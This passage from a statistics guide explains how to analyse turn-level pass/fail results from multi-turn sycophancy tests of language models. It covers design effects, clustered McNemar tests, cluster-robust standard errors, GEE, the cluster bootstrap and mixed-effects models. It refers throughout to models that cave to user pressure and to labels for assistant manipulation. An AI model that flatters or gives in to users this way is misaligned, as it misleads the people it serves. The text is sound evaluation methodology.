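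*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* follows Kish in treating the average length alone as a reasonable approximation. Rutterford and colleagues warn that using only the average understates the design effect, and they recommend allowing for unequal sizes when the coefficient of variation exceeds 0.23. Tests that stop when the model collapses can easily exceed that threshold. If half of the scenarios have two turn pairs and half have eight, the average is five and the coefficient of variation is 0.6. At a correlation of 0.4, the design effect is then 3.3, compared with 2.6 from the average length alone. The formula also treats the lengths as fixed, but in such a test they depend on how the model behaves.

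*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls the effective sample size a first-order heuristic when analysts use it in formulas for pass/fail data, because the design effect describes only the variance of the results and not their whole distribution. The effective sample size shows the scale of the problem well, but a developer should not base a close decision on a p-value calculated this way.

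### Two hundred pairs from 40 scenarios

The earlier example had 200 matched pairs, of which the new version fixed 30 and broke 12. McNemar's statistic was 7.71 and the p-value was about 0.006. Now suppose those 200 pairs are turn pairs from 40 scenarios with five turns each. The failure rate still falls from 40% to 31%, since clustering does not change the estimate.

With a within-scenario correlation of 0.4, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.6, so the 200 turn pairs carry about as much information as 77 independent pairs. Dividing McNemar's statistic by 2.6 reduces it to 2.97 and raises the p-value to about 0.085. The 95% confidence interval, which ran from a 2.8-point fall to a 15.2-point fall, now runs from a 1-point rise to a 19-point fall. Any correlation above about 0.25 is enough to raise the p-value over 0.05.

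McNemar's test gives the same p-value however the discordant pairs are distributed across scenarios, but the strength of the evidence depends on that distribution. Suppose the 30 fixed turn pairs came from six scenarios in which the new version did better at all five turns, and the 12 newly broken ones came from three scenarios in which it did worse at four turns each. The other 31 scenarios had no discordant pairs. The developer has then seen six scenarios improve and three get worse, and nine flips of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about half the time. The evidence for an improvement would be much stronger if the 42 discordant pairs were scattered across nearly all 40 scenarios.

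To estimate the design effect from this distribution, the developer can subtract the number of newly broken turn pairs from the number of fixed ones in each scenario and square the result. When scenarios have equal lengths and the overall difference is small, the sum of these squares divided by the number of discordant pairs roughly estimates the design effect. Here the estimate is (6 × 25 + 3 × 16) / 42, or 4.7, which is close to the maximum of 5. Dividing McNemar's statistic by this estimate lowers it to 1.64 and raises the p-value to 0.20.

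McCarthy (2007), in *Adjustment to the McNemar's Test for the Analysis of Clustered Matched-Pair Data*, shows the same thing with medical data. Doctors examined 51 glands in 21 patients with two types of scan. The first scan correctly cleared 46 glands and the second cleared 40. The scans disagreed on only eight glands, and the first was right on seven of them. McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.034. However, four of those seven glands belonged to two patients, and two tests that allow for clustering gave p-values of 0.090 and 0.128. The ordinary p-value was somewhat low even before accounting for clustering, since the exact test gives 0.070 for a seven-to-one split.

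Statisticians who work with such data consider this settled. Notes for an R package on CRAN, R's main public archive, describe McNemar's test as unsuitable for clustered data and offer four alternatives. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* compared patients' answers with those of their relatives. Each patient and relative answered several questions per topic, so the researchers used an adjusted test to avoid understating the standard error.

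The design effect also determines how often counting turns separately produces a false positive. In the ordinary test, a difference is significant when it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, with the standard error calculated as if turns were independent. At a design effect of 2.6, the real standard error is 1.61 times as large, so the threshold is only 1.22 real standard errors from zero. Chance alone produces a result beyond that threshold 22% of the time. The following table gives the results for 200 turn pairs from 40 scenarios, assuming no true average difference and enough scenarios for the normal approximation to hold.

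| Within-scenario correlation | Design effect | Effective sample size | True false-positive rate of a nominal 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 200 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 111 | 14% |
| 0.4 | 2.6 | 77 | 22% |
| 1 | 5.0 | 40 | 38% |

The problem gets worse with more turns per conversation. *Application of the hierarchical bootstrap to multi-level data in neuroscience* (2020) makes the same point about laboratory data, where taking more samples from each subject increases the need for correction. In conversations of 25 turns, a correlation of only 0.1 between turns in the same conversation gives a design effect of 3.4 and a false-positive rate of 29%. A developer who lengthens the conversations to make the test more demanding, and then counts every turn, also makes the p-value less trustworthy.

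### How strongly turns are related in real conversations

The correlation of 0.4 is an assumption. In *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, Schessl (2026) examined how much turns depend on one another in practice, using 202 conversations between four German-speaking users and ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude. The conversations ranged from 5 to 507 exchanges and contained 11,639 in total, each a user message and the model's reply.

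Schessl calculated 66 metrics for the exchanges, such as how far the meaning had moved since the previous one. A language model also labelled each exchange for three kinds of behaviour, including manipulation by the assistant. For each metric and label, Schessl measured the lag-1 autocorrelation, which is the correlation between neighbouring values in the same conversation. This varied enormously with how the metric was built:

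| Type of metric or label | Typical lag-1 autocorrelation |
|---|---|
| Running totals | 0.91 |
| Averages over a moving window | 0.71 |
| Wording and structure | 0.38 |
| Change in meaning since the last exchange | 0.17 |
| Timing and recovery | 0.05 |
| Manipulation label | 0.35 |
| The two other labels | 0.31 and 0.16 |

A running total carries every earlier exchange forward, so its high autocorrelation is expected. One metric that recorded only the change between consecutive exchanges had an autocorrelation of −0.39. Sycophancy verdicts on single replies look more like the labels than the running totals, although none of the three labels measures sycophancy.

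Schessl then ran 113 tests of whether a metric was correlated with a label. When Schessl treated all exchanges as independent, 65 of the correlations were significant after a standard adjustment for running many tests. Schessl rechecked these with a formula that reduces the sample size according to the autocorrelations of the metric and the label, and with a cluster bootstrap, which redraws whole conversations at random to see how much the result varies. Only 35 remained significant under both corrections, so 46.2% of the apparent findings were lost.

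Of the two corrections, the formula alone would have kept all 65 findings, while the bootstrap removed 30. Similarity between neighbouring exchanges is therefore only part of the problem, because whole conversations also differ from one another. One metric had a correlation of 0.186 with the manipulation label across 11,395 exchanges, which would be overwhelming evidence under an ordinary test, but its p-value with the bootstrap was 0.059. When Schessl subtracted each conversation's average from its values, the correlation shrank to 0.024. The metric mostly distinguished some conversations from others and did little to identify which exchanges within a conversation were manipulative.

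Some of the lost findings may have been real, because a corrected test has less power and misses some real correlations. Schessl therefore describes the 46.2% as disagreement between two procedures. Treating values at the start of conversations differently would have reduced it to 36.1%. Some evidence suggests that the correction removed the weaker findings. Schessl repeated the classification on 152 of the conversations, then checked the results on 36 not used in the earlier work. Of the 35 findings that had survived correction, 10 replicated, compared with 2 of the 21 that had passed only the ordinary test. These numbers are small, and the same user supplied most of the exchanges in both sets.

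Simulations can measure false positives directly, because the researcher knows that no true correlation exists. Schessl generated artificial data with the same number and lengths of conversations as the real data, using 60 combinations of settings and 5,000 datasets for each. When either the metric or the label had no autocorrelation, the ordinary test's false-positive rate stayed between 4.7% and 5.7%. When both were autocorrelated, the rate rose with the strength of the autocorrelations, reaching 70.6% at values of 0.95 for the metric and 0.97 for the label. With label autocorrelation close to that in the real conversations, the maximum was about 20%. The two corrections together kept the rate between 4.2% and 6.2% in all settings.

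The settings in which the ordinary test worked give a developer little reassurance about a before-and-after test. They show that the test can remain valid, even if the metric is strongly autocorrelated, when the label changes independently from turn to turn. In a before-and-after test, the label is the model version, which stays the same for a whole conversation, so dependence between failures directly affects the error of the estimated difference.

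Schessl's results also come from an unusual set of conversations, in which one of the four users supplied 79.1% of the exchanges. Leaving out one user at a time gave shares of lost findings between 43.3% and 67.5%, and eight of the 35 surviving correlations changed sign in at least one of these checks. The labelling may also have added to the autocorrelation, because the model that assigned the labels processed long conversations in batches and was given its last five sets of labels with each new batch. Tang and colleagues' judge was given only the current turn, which removes one way for verdicts to influence each other.

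Correction changed much less in three public collections of conversations between people, where Schessl tested standard measures such as message length and sentiment against human labels. It removed none of the 23 significant findings in DailyDialog, a set of everyday dialogues; none of the 11 in MELD, which has sentiment labels; and one of the 19 in Switchboard, a set of telephone conversations. Each collection had more than 1,000 conversations, and their labels had near-zero or negative autocorrelations. Counting turns separately can therefore lead to the right decisions when there are many conversations and verdicts do not persist from one turn to the next.

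The intervals may still be too narrow in such cases. Schessl calculated 24 correlations in a fourth collection, of counselling demonstrations, and bootstrapped their confidence intervals in two ways, by redrawing single utterances and by redrawing whole videos. Redrawing videos widened the intervals by a median factor of 1.7, which corresponds to a design effect of about 3, and reduced the number that excluded zero from 22 to 17.

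None of these figures can be used as the within-scenario correlation in a sycophancy test. Schessl studied correlations between metrics and labels within one set of conversations, with no intervention and no matched runs. Pairing would remove some of the differences between conversations that made so many of those findings disappear. It would not remove differences in how conversations respond to a new prompt or random variation between runs, and Schessl's data cannot measure either. The 46.2% could therefore be higher or lower than the share of before-and-after results that would fail.

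Developers have to estimate the correlation from their own turn pairs, and Rutterford and colleagues warn that such estimates are often very uncertain. Developers also need to run both versions on the same scenarios. Running the old version twice and treating the second run as the "after" test would show how much correlation comes from chance, but not how much arises because the change affects some scenarios more than others.

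## Keeping the turns and correcting the standard errors

Counting every turn separately gives the right average difference between the two versions of a model but the wrong standard error, so an analyst can keep all the turns and correct only the standard error.

A cluster-robust standard error is based on how much whole scenarios differ from one another. It allows any pattern of correlation among the turns within a scenario, so neighbouring turns can be more alike than distant ones, and the correlation can be strong in some scenarios and absent in others. The analyst does not have to estimate a single within-scenario correlation, but the method needs a fairly large number of scenarios to be reliable.

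### Building the standard error by hand

The following table shows an invented test with five scenarios of four turns each. As before, +1 marks a fixed turn pair and −1 a newly broken one.

| Scenario | Differences at turns 1 to 4 | Sum | Deviation from the expected sum of 1 | Squared deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1, +1, +1, +1 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| B | +1, 0, +1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
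| D | +1, −1, 0, 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| E | 0, 0, −1, 0 | −1 | −2 | 4 |
| Total | | 5 | 0 | 16 |

The differences add up to 5 over 20 turn pairs, so the failure rate fell by 25 percentage points. A scenario that improved by this average would have a sum of 4 × 0.25 = 1. Subtracting 1 from each scenario's sum gives its deviation, and the squared deviations add up to 16. Dividing the square root of 16 by the 20 turn pairs gives a standard error of 4 / 20 = 0.2, or 20 percentage points.

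The ordinary standard error uses the same data but squares each turn pair's deviation from 0.25 before adding. The 20 squares total 7.75, which gives a standard error of only 14 points.

Scenarios A and D show why the order of squaring and summing matters. Squaring the deviations before summing them gives 2.25 for both scenarios. Summing first gives different results. In scenario A, all four turn pairs are above average, so their deviations add up and the squared sum is 9. In scenario D, the deviations partly cancel and the squared sum is 1. If turns were independent, these differences would balance out over many scenarios and the two methods would give about the same answer. When turns in the same scenario tend to deviate in the same direction, scenarios like A are more common and the cluster-robust standard error is larger.

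Miller gives this calculation as a formula for comparing two models on questions that come in related groups:

standard error = (1/N) × √[ Σ_c Σ_i Σ_j (d_ic − d̄)(d_jc − d̄) ].

N is the total number of turn pairs, d_ic is the difference at turn i of scenario c, and d̄ is the average difference. For each scenario, the two inner sums multiply every turn's deviation from d̄ by itself and by every other turn's deviation, which gives the square of the scenario's total deviation. The terms where i and j are the same turn make up the ordinary variance, and the remaining terms add the covariance between turns.

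In most statistical software, the analyst can regress the turn differences on a constant and cluster the standard errors by scenario. Regressing the raw scores on the model version gives the same result if every turn has a reply from both versions. Clustering by conversation instead would treat the before and after conversations as unrelated and lose the benefit of pairing. Reruns of a scenario also belong in the same cluster.

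### The link with scenario averages

With equal numbers of turns, this method is almost the same as averaging each scenario's differences and running a paired t-test. Suppose there are K scenarios with m turn pairs each, so N = Km, and let d̄_k be the average difference in scenario k. The deviations in that scenario add up to m(d̄_k − d̄). Putting this into Miller's formula gives a variance of

Σ m²(d̄_k − d̄)² / (Km)² = Σ (d̄_k − d̄)² / K².

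The number of turns has cancelled. The paired t-test on the K averages uses

Σ (d̄_k − d̄)² / [K(K − 1)].

The clustered variance is (K − 1)/K times the t-test's variance. In the five-scenario example, the averages are 100%, 50%, 0%, 0% and −25%, which give a standard error of 22.4 points for the t-test and 20 points with clustering. The two standard errors differ by 1.3% with 40 scenarios and by about 0.25% with 200. Many regression programs multiply the clustered variance by K/(K − 1), which removes the difference.

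Much of the dispute over whether to analyse turns or conversations therefore makes no practical difference. A developer who reports 1,000 turn pairs with cluster-robust standard errors has the same evidence for an overall improvement as one who reports 200 scenario averages, so keeping the turns adds no power. Researchers can still disagree about whether to score a conversation by its share of failing turns or by whether it contains any failure, but that depends on which behaviour they want to measure.

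Turn-level data are more useful for questions about the turns themselves. A developer may want to know whether a new system prompt works at first but loses its effect as the user keeps pushing. The developer can test this by adding the turn number to the regression, and clustering by scenario corrects the standard error.

The correction can be large. In the earlier example with 200 turn pairs from 40 scenarios, the failure rate fell by 9 points, but only nine scenarios had any discordant pairs. The ordinary standard error is 3.2 points and the cluster-robust one is 6.9. With the cluster-robust error, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 4.5-point rise in the failure rate to a 22.5-point fall.

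### When conversations differ in length

When conversations differ in length, the average over turn pairs can differ from the average over scenarios. Averaging over turn pairs gives a 12-turn scenario three times the weight of a four-turn one, while averaging over scenarios weights them equally.

Suppose scenario A in the small example had run for 12 turns and the new version had done better at every one. Scenario A's average difference would still be 100 points, so the average over scenarios would stay at 25 points, with a standard error of 22. But the average over turn pairs would rise to 46 points, with a standard error of 27, because scenario A would supply 12 of the 28 turn pairs. Scenario A alone would account for almost three quarters of the sum of squares.

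The average over turns estimates how much the share of sycophantic replies fell, while the average over scenarios estimates the improvement in a typical scenario. The second seems more useful when a simulated user decides how long each conversation lasts, since those lengths may have little to do with how long real users argue.

Statisticians call cluster size "informative" when it is related to the outcome. *An Association Test for Ordinal Outcomes in Clustered Data* (2026) describes one remedy, picking one observation at random from each cluster. The selected observations are independent and every cluster counts equally, but a single draw discards most of the data.

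Tests that stop when the model collapses have a more serious problem. If either version collapses early, the scenario yields few turn pairs, so an average over turns gives the least weight to the scenarios where the old version was weakest and the change had the most room to help. A cluster-robust standard error cannot fix this, because it changes the estimated uncertainty but not the average itself. Comparing when each version first failed is safer in such tests.

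### McNemar's test for clustered pairs

Medical statisticians often have pass/fail results from more than one tooth, eye or gland per patient, and have adapted McNemar's test to such data in several ways. In a sycophancy test, the scenario corresponds to the patient. Let b_k be the number of turn pairs in scenario k that the new version fixed, and c_k the number it broke.

Eliasziw and Donner (1991), in *Application of the McNemar test to non-independent matched pair data*, keep McNemar's statistic and divide it by an estimated design effect. Ozenne (2019), in *McNemar Test for non-Independant Observations*, provides R code in which the divisor is

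1 + ρ × Σ S_k(S_k − 1) / Σ S_k,

where S_k is the number of discordant pairs in scenario k. The fraction is the average number of other discordant pairs that share a scenario with a given discordant pair. The correlation ρ measures how consistently discordant pairs in the same scenario point in the same direction. If no scenario has more than one discordant pair, the divisor is 1 and the result is the ordinary McNemar's test.

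In the 40-scenario example, each discordant pair shares its scenario with 3.7 others on average, and all the discordant pairs within a scenario point the same way, so ρ is 1. The divisor is then 4.71, which matches the earlier rough estimate of the design effect, and the statistic is again 1.64. The method uses one correlation for all scenarios, which is a weakness because a new prompt may affect some conversations from start to finish and others at only one turn.

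Obuchowski (1998), in *On the comparison of correlated proportions for clustered data*, avoids estimating a correlation. The variance comes directly from the differences between scenarios, and the statistic simplifies to

[(K − 1)/K] × [Σ (b_k − c_k)]² / Σ (b_k − c_k)².

Obuchowski's statistic is very close to the square of the ratio of the average difference to its cluster-robust standard error. The main difference is that Obuchowski measures each scenario's deviation from zero, the value under the null hypothesis, while Miller measures it from the observed average. In the example, Obuchowski's statistic is 1.60, with a p-value of 0.21.

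Durkalski, Palesch and colleagues argued in *Analysis of clustered matched‐pair data* (2003) that existing tests performed inconsistently when clusters differed in size, correlation or success rate. Their test also needs no model of the correlation, but it divides each scenario's b_k − c_k by its number of turn pairs before adding, so every scenario has equal weight whatever its length. If all scenarios are equally long, the division cancels and the statistic is the same as Obuchowski's without the factor (K − 1)/K. In the example, the statistic is 1.64, the same as Eliasziw and Donner's.

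*Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* shows how this test behaves on real data from 33 patients and their relatives. Patients and relatives disagreed on 60 answers about the patient's exposure to asbestos, but the disagreements went in both directions and the statistic was only 0.15. They disagreed on 30 answers about smoking, but the statistic was 5.57, with a p-value of 0.02.

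Yang, Sun and Hardin (2010), in *A note on the tests for clustered matched-pair binary data*, proposed a modified version of Obuchowski's test and compared it with the original and with Durkalski's test in simulations. The modified test had a false-positive rate close to the intended level and more power, while Obuchowski's original was the most conservative. They recommend the modified test when clusters are equal in size or when there are at least about 50 clusters. For fewer clusters of unequal size, they suggest Durkalski's test.

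Gopstein (2018), in *Statistical Methods for Analyzing Clustered Matched Pair Data*, documents an R package that runs all four tests and uses Yang's by default. It includes the gland scans that McCarthy analysed and a survey of 29 psychiatrists and their patients. Each psychiatrist had between one and eight patients in the survey, for a total of 135 pairs, and both sides said whether a given concern was relevant to the patient. The tests give these statistics, where anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level:

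| Test | Gland scans (21 patients) | Psychiatric survey (29 psychiatrists) |
|---|---|---|
| McNemar, ignoring clusters | 4.50 | 11.85 |
| Eliasziw and Donner | 3.66 | 10.23 |
| Yang, Sun and Hardin | 3.13 | 8.43 |
| Obuchowski | 2.86 | 7.19 |
| Durkalski and colleagues | 2.32 | 7.54 |

After any of the four corrections, the survey result is still significant but the scan result is not, with p-values from 0.056 to 0.13. The choice of correction matters less than the decision to correct at all, although it could matter in a close case.

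Medical researchers now use these tests to evaluate AI systems. The right cluster depends on what the results have in common. *Real-Time AI-Based ACR TI-RADS Classification of Thyroid Nodules on the Ultrasound Console* (2026) compares software with an expert panel and uses Durkalski's test because some patients have several nodules. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) uses Obuchowski's test and clusters cases by the pair of readers who judged them rather than by woman.

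A permutation test is another option. Ozenne includes a version that swaps the two labels for a whole cluster at once. In the 40-scenario example, only nine scenarios have any discordant pairs, so there are 512 ways to swap their labels. In 94 of them, the difference is at least as large as the observed one, which gives a p-value of 0.18. Swapping the labels of each turn pair separately would overstate the evidence, as the ordinary test does.

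### Generalised estimating equations

Generalised estimating equations, or GEE, extend cluster-robust standard errors to a wider range of regressions. The analyst specifies how the average outcome depends on the model version and any other variables of interest, such as the turn number. The analyst then chooses a "working correlation", a guess about how turns in the same scenario are related. An "independence" structure treats them as unrelated, an "exchangeable" one gives every pair of turns the same correlation, and an "autoregressive" one lets the correlation weaken as turns get further apart.

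The software first fits the regression as if turns were independent. It then estimates the working correlation from the residuals, uses that estimate to reweight the observations, and refits the regression. It repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing.

*Assessing outcomes of large-scale public health interventions* gives the general form. Each cluster contributes one term, U_k(β), and the estimate is the value of β that makes these terms sum to zero. The standard error comes from a "sandwich" formula, in which two copies of one matrix surround another that estimates the variation between clusters. To get the middle matrix, the formula multiplies each cluster's term by itself and adds the results, just as Miller's formula squares each scenario's total deviation.

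With many scenarios, the sandwich formula gives a valid standard error even if the guess about the correlation is wrong. A poor guess mainly makes the estimate less precise. For a plain average of turn differences, the independence structure reproduces Miller's result, and so does the exchangeable structure when scenarios have equal numbers of turns.

When scenarios differ in length, the working correlation also affects the estimate. An exchangeable structure gives a scenario with m turn pairs a weight of m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ], where ρ is the correlation. Scenarios are therefore weighted by their number of turn pairs when ρ is 0 and equally when ρ is 1. In the small example where scenario A has 12 turns, a correlation of 0.4 gives an estimated fall of 28 points, compared with 46 when turns have equal weight and 25 when scenarios do. An analyst who uses the software's default setting may not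 realise that it affects whether the estimate is closer to the average across turns or the average across scenarios.

GEE can also use replies that have no partner in the other version. *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* applies GEE to the difference between two rates when some pairs are incomplete. But standard GEE assumes that results go missing for reasons unrelated to the outcome, which is false if a conversation stopped because the model collapsed.

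Some evaluations of language models already use the method. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (2026), five models answered the same 100 questions about orthodontics. The study compares the models with McNemar's test, since each model gave one answer per question. It compares groups of questions using GEE with an exchangeable correlation, treating the five answers to each question as a cluster.

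### Resampling whole scenarios

The cluster bootstrap replaces the variance formula with repeated random draws from the data. For a test with K scenarios, it works as follows:

1. Draw K scenarios at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. For each scenario drawn, include every turn from both the before and after conversations, along with any reruns.
3. Calculate the fall in the failure rate in this new dataset.
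4. Repeat the first three steps several thousand times.
5. Use the standard deviation of the results as the standard error, and the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as a 95% confidence interval.

Drawing scenarios imitates what would happen if the developer wrote new scenarios and ran the test again. Drawing individual turns would imitate a test in which every turn came from a different scenario, and would give a standard error as misleading as the ordinary one. Drawing the before and after conversations separately would lose the pairing.

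When all scenarios have the same number of turns, the bootstrap standard error of the average difference settles at the value from Miller's formula after enough repetitions. In the five-scenario example, that value is 20 points. Miller therefore considers bootstrapping unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimate is complicated.

The bootstrap can also be used for more complicated estimates. For example, a developer may prefer to report a fall in the failure rate from 40% to 31% as a 22.5% relative reduction, or to report the median turn at which each version first gave in. The bootstrap recalculates the chosen quantity in every redrawn dataset, so the analyst doesn't need a new standard error formula for each one.

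*Reevaluating Heart Transplant Compatibility* (2026) uses the cluster bootstrap for this reason. The study compares two ways of judging whether a donor heart is the right size, using 594 offers to 22 patients. It resamples patients 2,000 times to find a confidence interval for a measure of agreement between the two methods. It also reports a McNemar test that treats every offer as independent, but its main comparison is at the patient level. With only 22 patients to resample, even the bootstrap interval may be too narrow.

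### Measured sizes of the correction

Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H include several questions about each reading passage, and MGSM has each mathematics question in ten languages.

| Benchmark | Average questions per cluster | Ordinary standard error (points) | Cluster-robust standard error (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
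| DROP | 16 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H | 3 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM | 10 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

Squaring the ratio gives the design effect. It is about 9 for DROP, so DROP's 9,622 questions measure a model's score about as precisely as 1,000 independent questions would. Miller concludes that the confidence intervals Meta published for its Llama 3 models on reading benchmarks were probably too narrow. The MGSM ratio implies a correlation of about 0.28 between translations of the same question. With the same correlation between turns, five-turn conversations would have a ratio of about 1.5.

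Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, found corrections of similar size in simulated data. Each dataset had 250 clusters of pass/fail scores, with 8 to 16 questions per cluster in two of the settings and 8 to 24 in the third. The cluster-robust standard error was on average 1.4, 1.6 and 2.1 times the ordinary one as the clustering grew stronger. The setting with the largest ratio had both the strongest correlation and the largest clusters, so that ratio can't be attributed to either one alone.

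Both sets of ratios are for one model's average score, not for a paired difference between two versions. Pairing removes the difficulty that both versions share, but not differences in how scenarios respond to the change, so the ratio for a before-and-after comparison could be much smaller or larger.

A developer can calculate the ratio from the test's own turn pairs. Mandujano Reyes recommends reporting the ordinary result next to the corrected one where possible, because the gap shows how much the clustering matters. Miller suggests giving the number of clusters as well as the number of questions. For the invented test, that would mean reporting a 9-point fall with a cluster-robust standard error of 6.9 points (3.2 if turns are treated as independent), based on 200 turn pairs from 40 scenarios.

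## Modelling the correlation with mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model describes where the correlation between turns comes from, whereas a cluster-robust standard error only allows for it. The model combines fixed effects, which are the same for every scenario, with random effects, which differ between scenarios, and estimates how widely the random effects vary.

Supporters of these models see that variation as a finding. A 9-point average fall in the failure rate could mean that a new system prompt helps slightly everywhere, or helps a lot in some scenarios and does harm in others. A developer might launch the prompt in the first case and rewrite it in the second. Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, object to treating such variation as a mere nuisance, because an average effect close to zero can hide reliable effects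 in opposite directions.

Evaluators can also use one mixed-effects model to answer several questions at once. In *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) criticise t-tests for making evaluators pick a few variables and average over the rest. A single mixed-effects model can include several new prompts, the position of each turn and conversations of different lengths.

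### A model for turn failures

Since each turn either passes or fails, the usual choice is a logistic model, which predicts the log-odds of failure. The odds are the probability of failure divided by the probability of passing, so a 40% failure rate has odds of 0.67. The logarithm of the odds can take any value, which means the model can add effects together without predicting a failure rate below 0% or above 100%.

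A model for a before-and-after test could be

log-odds of failure = β₀ + β₁ × new + β₂ × turn + a + b × new.

Here "new" is 0 for the old version and 1 for the new one, and "turn" is 0 for the first reply, 1 for the second and so on. The fixed effects describe a typical scenario: β₀ is its starting level, β₁ is the effect of the change and β₂ is the effect of each further turn. The random intercept, a, is how much a scenario's starting level differs from β₀, and the random slope, b, is how much its response to the change differs from β₁. The model assumes that a and b follow normal distributions centred on zero, and the software estimates their variances and the correlation between them.

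Suppose β₀ is −1, β₁ is −0.6 and β₂ is 0.3. In a typical scenario, the change reduces the failure rate from 27% to 17% at the first turn and from 55% to 40% at the fifth. In a scenario where b is 0.6, the change has no effect. If b has a standard deviation of 0.2, the change helps in almost every scenario. If the standard deviation is 1.2, the change raises the failure rate in about 31% of scenarios, even though the typical effect is the same.

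The analyst can add a new × turn interaction to test whether the effect fades as the user keeps pushing. Each additional prompt gets its own coefficient and random slope. When conversations differ in length, the model gives more weight to scenarios with more information and pulls the estimates for scenarios with short conversations towards the average (partial pooling).

Tests that stop when the model being tested collapses also cause less trouble for mixed-effects models than for generalised estimating equations. The decision to stop depends only on scores the judge has already recorded, which a mixed-effects model can account for. But this works only if the mixed-effects model describes the turns correctly, and that cannot be checked after the collapse because there are no replies.

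The model's main assumption is that turns are independent given a scenario's a and b. It fails if a concession at turn 2 makes another at turn 3 more likely. As Mandujano Reyes notes, a random intercept gives every pair of observations in a cluster the same covariance, whereas Miller's cluster-robust formula allows any pattern of covariance within a cluster. A large gap between the model's standard error and the cluster-robust one therefore suggests that the model is misspecified.

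With only one run per version, the estimated variance of b overstates how differently scenarios respond to the new prompt. The model cannot distinguish a scenario that responds badly from a conversation spoiled by an unlucky early reply, so the variance of b includes both. The standard error of the average effect also includes both, which is correct. If the developer reruns each scenario, the analyst can add a random effect for each conversation to separate the two sources of variation.

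### Why a random intercept is not enough

Many analysts include only the random intercept. It captures each scenario's difficulty, which pairing already cancels, but not the differences in how scenarios respond to the change.

The effect on the standard error is easiest to see in percentage points. As before, let τ² be the variance of the improvement across scenarios and σ² the variance of the remaining noise in each turn pair. With K scenarios of m turn pairs each, the true variance of the estimated fall is

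(τ² + σ²/m) / K.

Longer conversations reduce only the second term, so the variance cannot fall below τ²/K. A model with only a random intercept has no term for τ², so it treats that variation as extra noise that is independent from turn to turn. The variance it reports is about

[σ² + τ² × m/(2m − 1)] / (Km),

which shrinks towards zero as conversations get longer. The following table compares the two standard errors for 40 scenarios, using the variance from the earlier 200-pair example (0.20 per turn pair) and a within-scenario correlation of 0.4.

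| Turns per conversation | True standard error (points) | Standard error with a random intercept only (points) | False-positive rate of a nominal 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.1 | 2.9 | 27% |
| 10 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 41% |
| 25 | 4.6 | 1.3 | 59% |

With five turns, this more sophisticated method has an even higher false-positive rate than counting every turn pair separately, which gives 22%.

A random slope fixes this by giving τ² its own term. In a linear model with equally long conversations, the test of the average effect then matches a paired t-test on the scenario averages, so it has no extra power.

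### The case for full models

Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013) made the best-known case for including random slopes in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*. They imagine a pet-food company that compares two recipes over 28 days, recording 56 meals from only seven cats. Some cats eat more of everything, which a random intercept captures. Some also prefer one recipe, which the model can capture only with a random slope. Without the slope, strong preferences in a few cats can look like evidence about cats in general.

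Their rule is to include a random slope for any effect when each unit is observed several times under each condition. This applies to a before-and-after test with several turns per conversation.

Barr and colleagues tested the rule on simulated experiments in which 24 people responded to 12 or 24 items, and both people and items varied in their response to the treatment. When the treatment had no average effect, models with only random intercepts gave false positives 44% of the time with 12 items and 50% with 24, compared with about 6% for the full models. The intercept-only models also seemed much better at detecting real effects, with power of 85% to 94% compared with 46% to 61%. But after the significance thresholds were adjusted for the excess false positives, the full models had more power.

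Matuschek and colleagues replied that full models can reduce power. They simulated 50 people responding to 20 items. When the treatment effect was the same for every person and item, the full model detected a real effect 36% of the time, compared with 46% for the intercept-only model. The full model's false-positive rate was 3%, which was lower than necessary. They recommend starting with the full model and removing random effects that the data do not support, using a lenient threshold to avoid removing too many. In their simulations, this approach had more power than the full model when slopes varied little, and its worst-case false-positive rate was about the same.

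The loss of power is probably smaller in a sycophancy test. The full model in that simulation had random slopes for both people and items. With a slope for only one of them, power was 40% or 43%, depending on which. A simple before-and-after test needs only one slope, for scenarios. The simulated loss also occurred when the effect was the same for every person and item, which is unlikely for a prompt that can help only where the old version fails.

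Full models become harder to justify as the questions get more complicated. According to *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models* (Barr, 2013), an interaction needs its own random slope if all its factors vary within a unit. Model version and turn position both vary within a scenario, so a full model of whether the effect fades has four random effects per scenario, with four variances and six correlations to estimate. Forty scenarios with pass/fail scores are unlikely to provide enough data to estimate that many.

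### When the software cannot fit the model

The software searches for the best-fitting values step by step, and with complex models it may never converge on an answer. Barr and colleagues acknowledge that this happens more often with pass/fail data, because each score carries little information and estimation is difficult when rates are near 0% or 100%. A very successful new prompt would cause this problem, since most scenarios would have no failures left.

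Researchers disagree about what such a failure means. Bates, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Parsimonious Mixed Models*, argue that the model is usually too complex for the data and should be simplified. *Mixed Effects Models are Sometimes Terrible* (2017) finds no clear support for this in the statistical literature. It also lists some workarounds researchers use, such as removing slopes at random until the model fits or ignoring the error message.

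*Confronting Quasi-Separation in Logistic Mixed Effects for Linguistic Data* (2016) gives an example from a study of speech perception. The researchers could fit the model with standard software only after removing every random effect except an intercept for each person. With a Bayesian version, they could fit the full model, and they found variation in all the random effects. A Bayesian estimate of a variance is almost never exactly zero, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Still, the example shows that a failed fit doesn't prove a slope is unnecessary.

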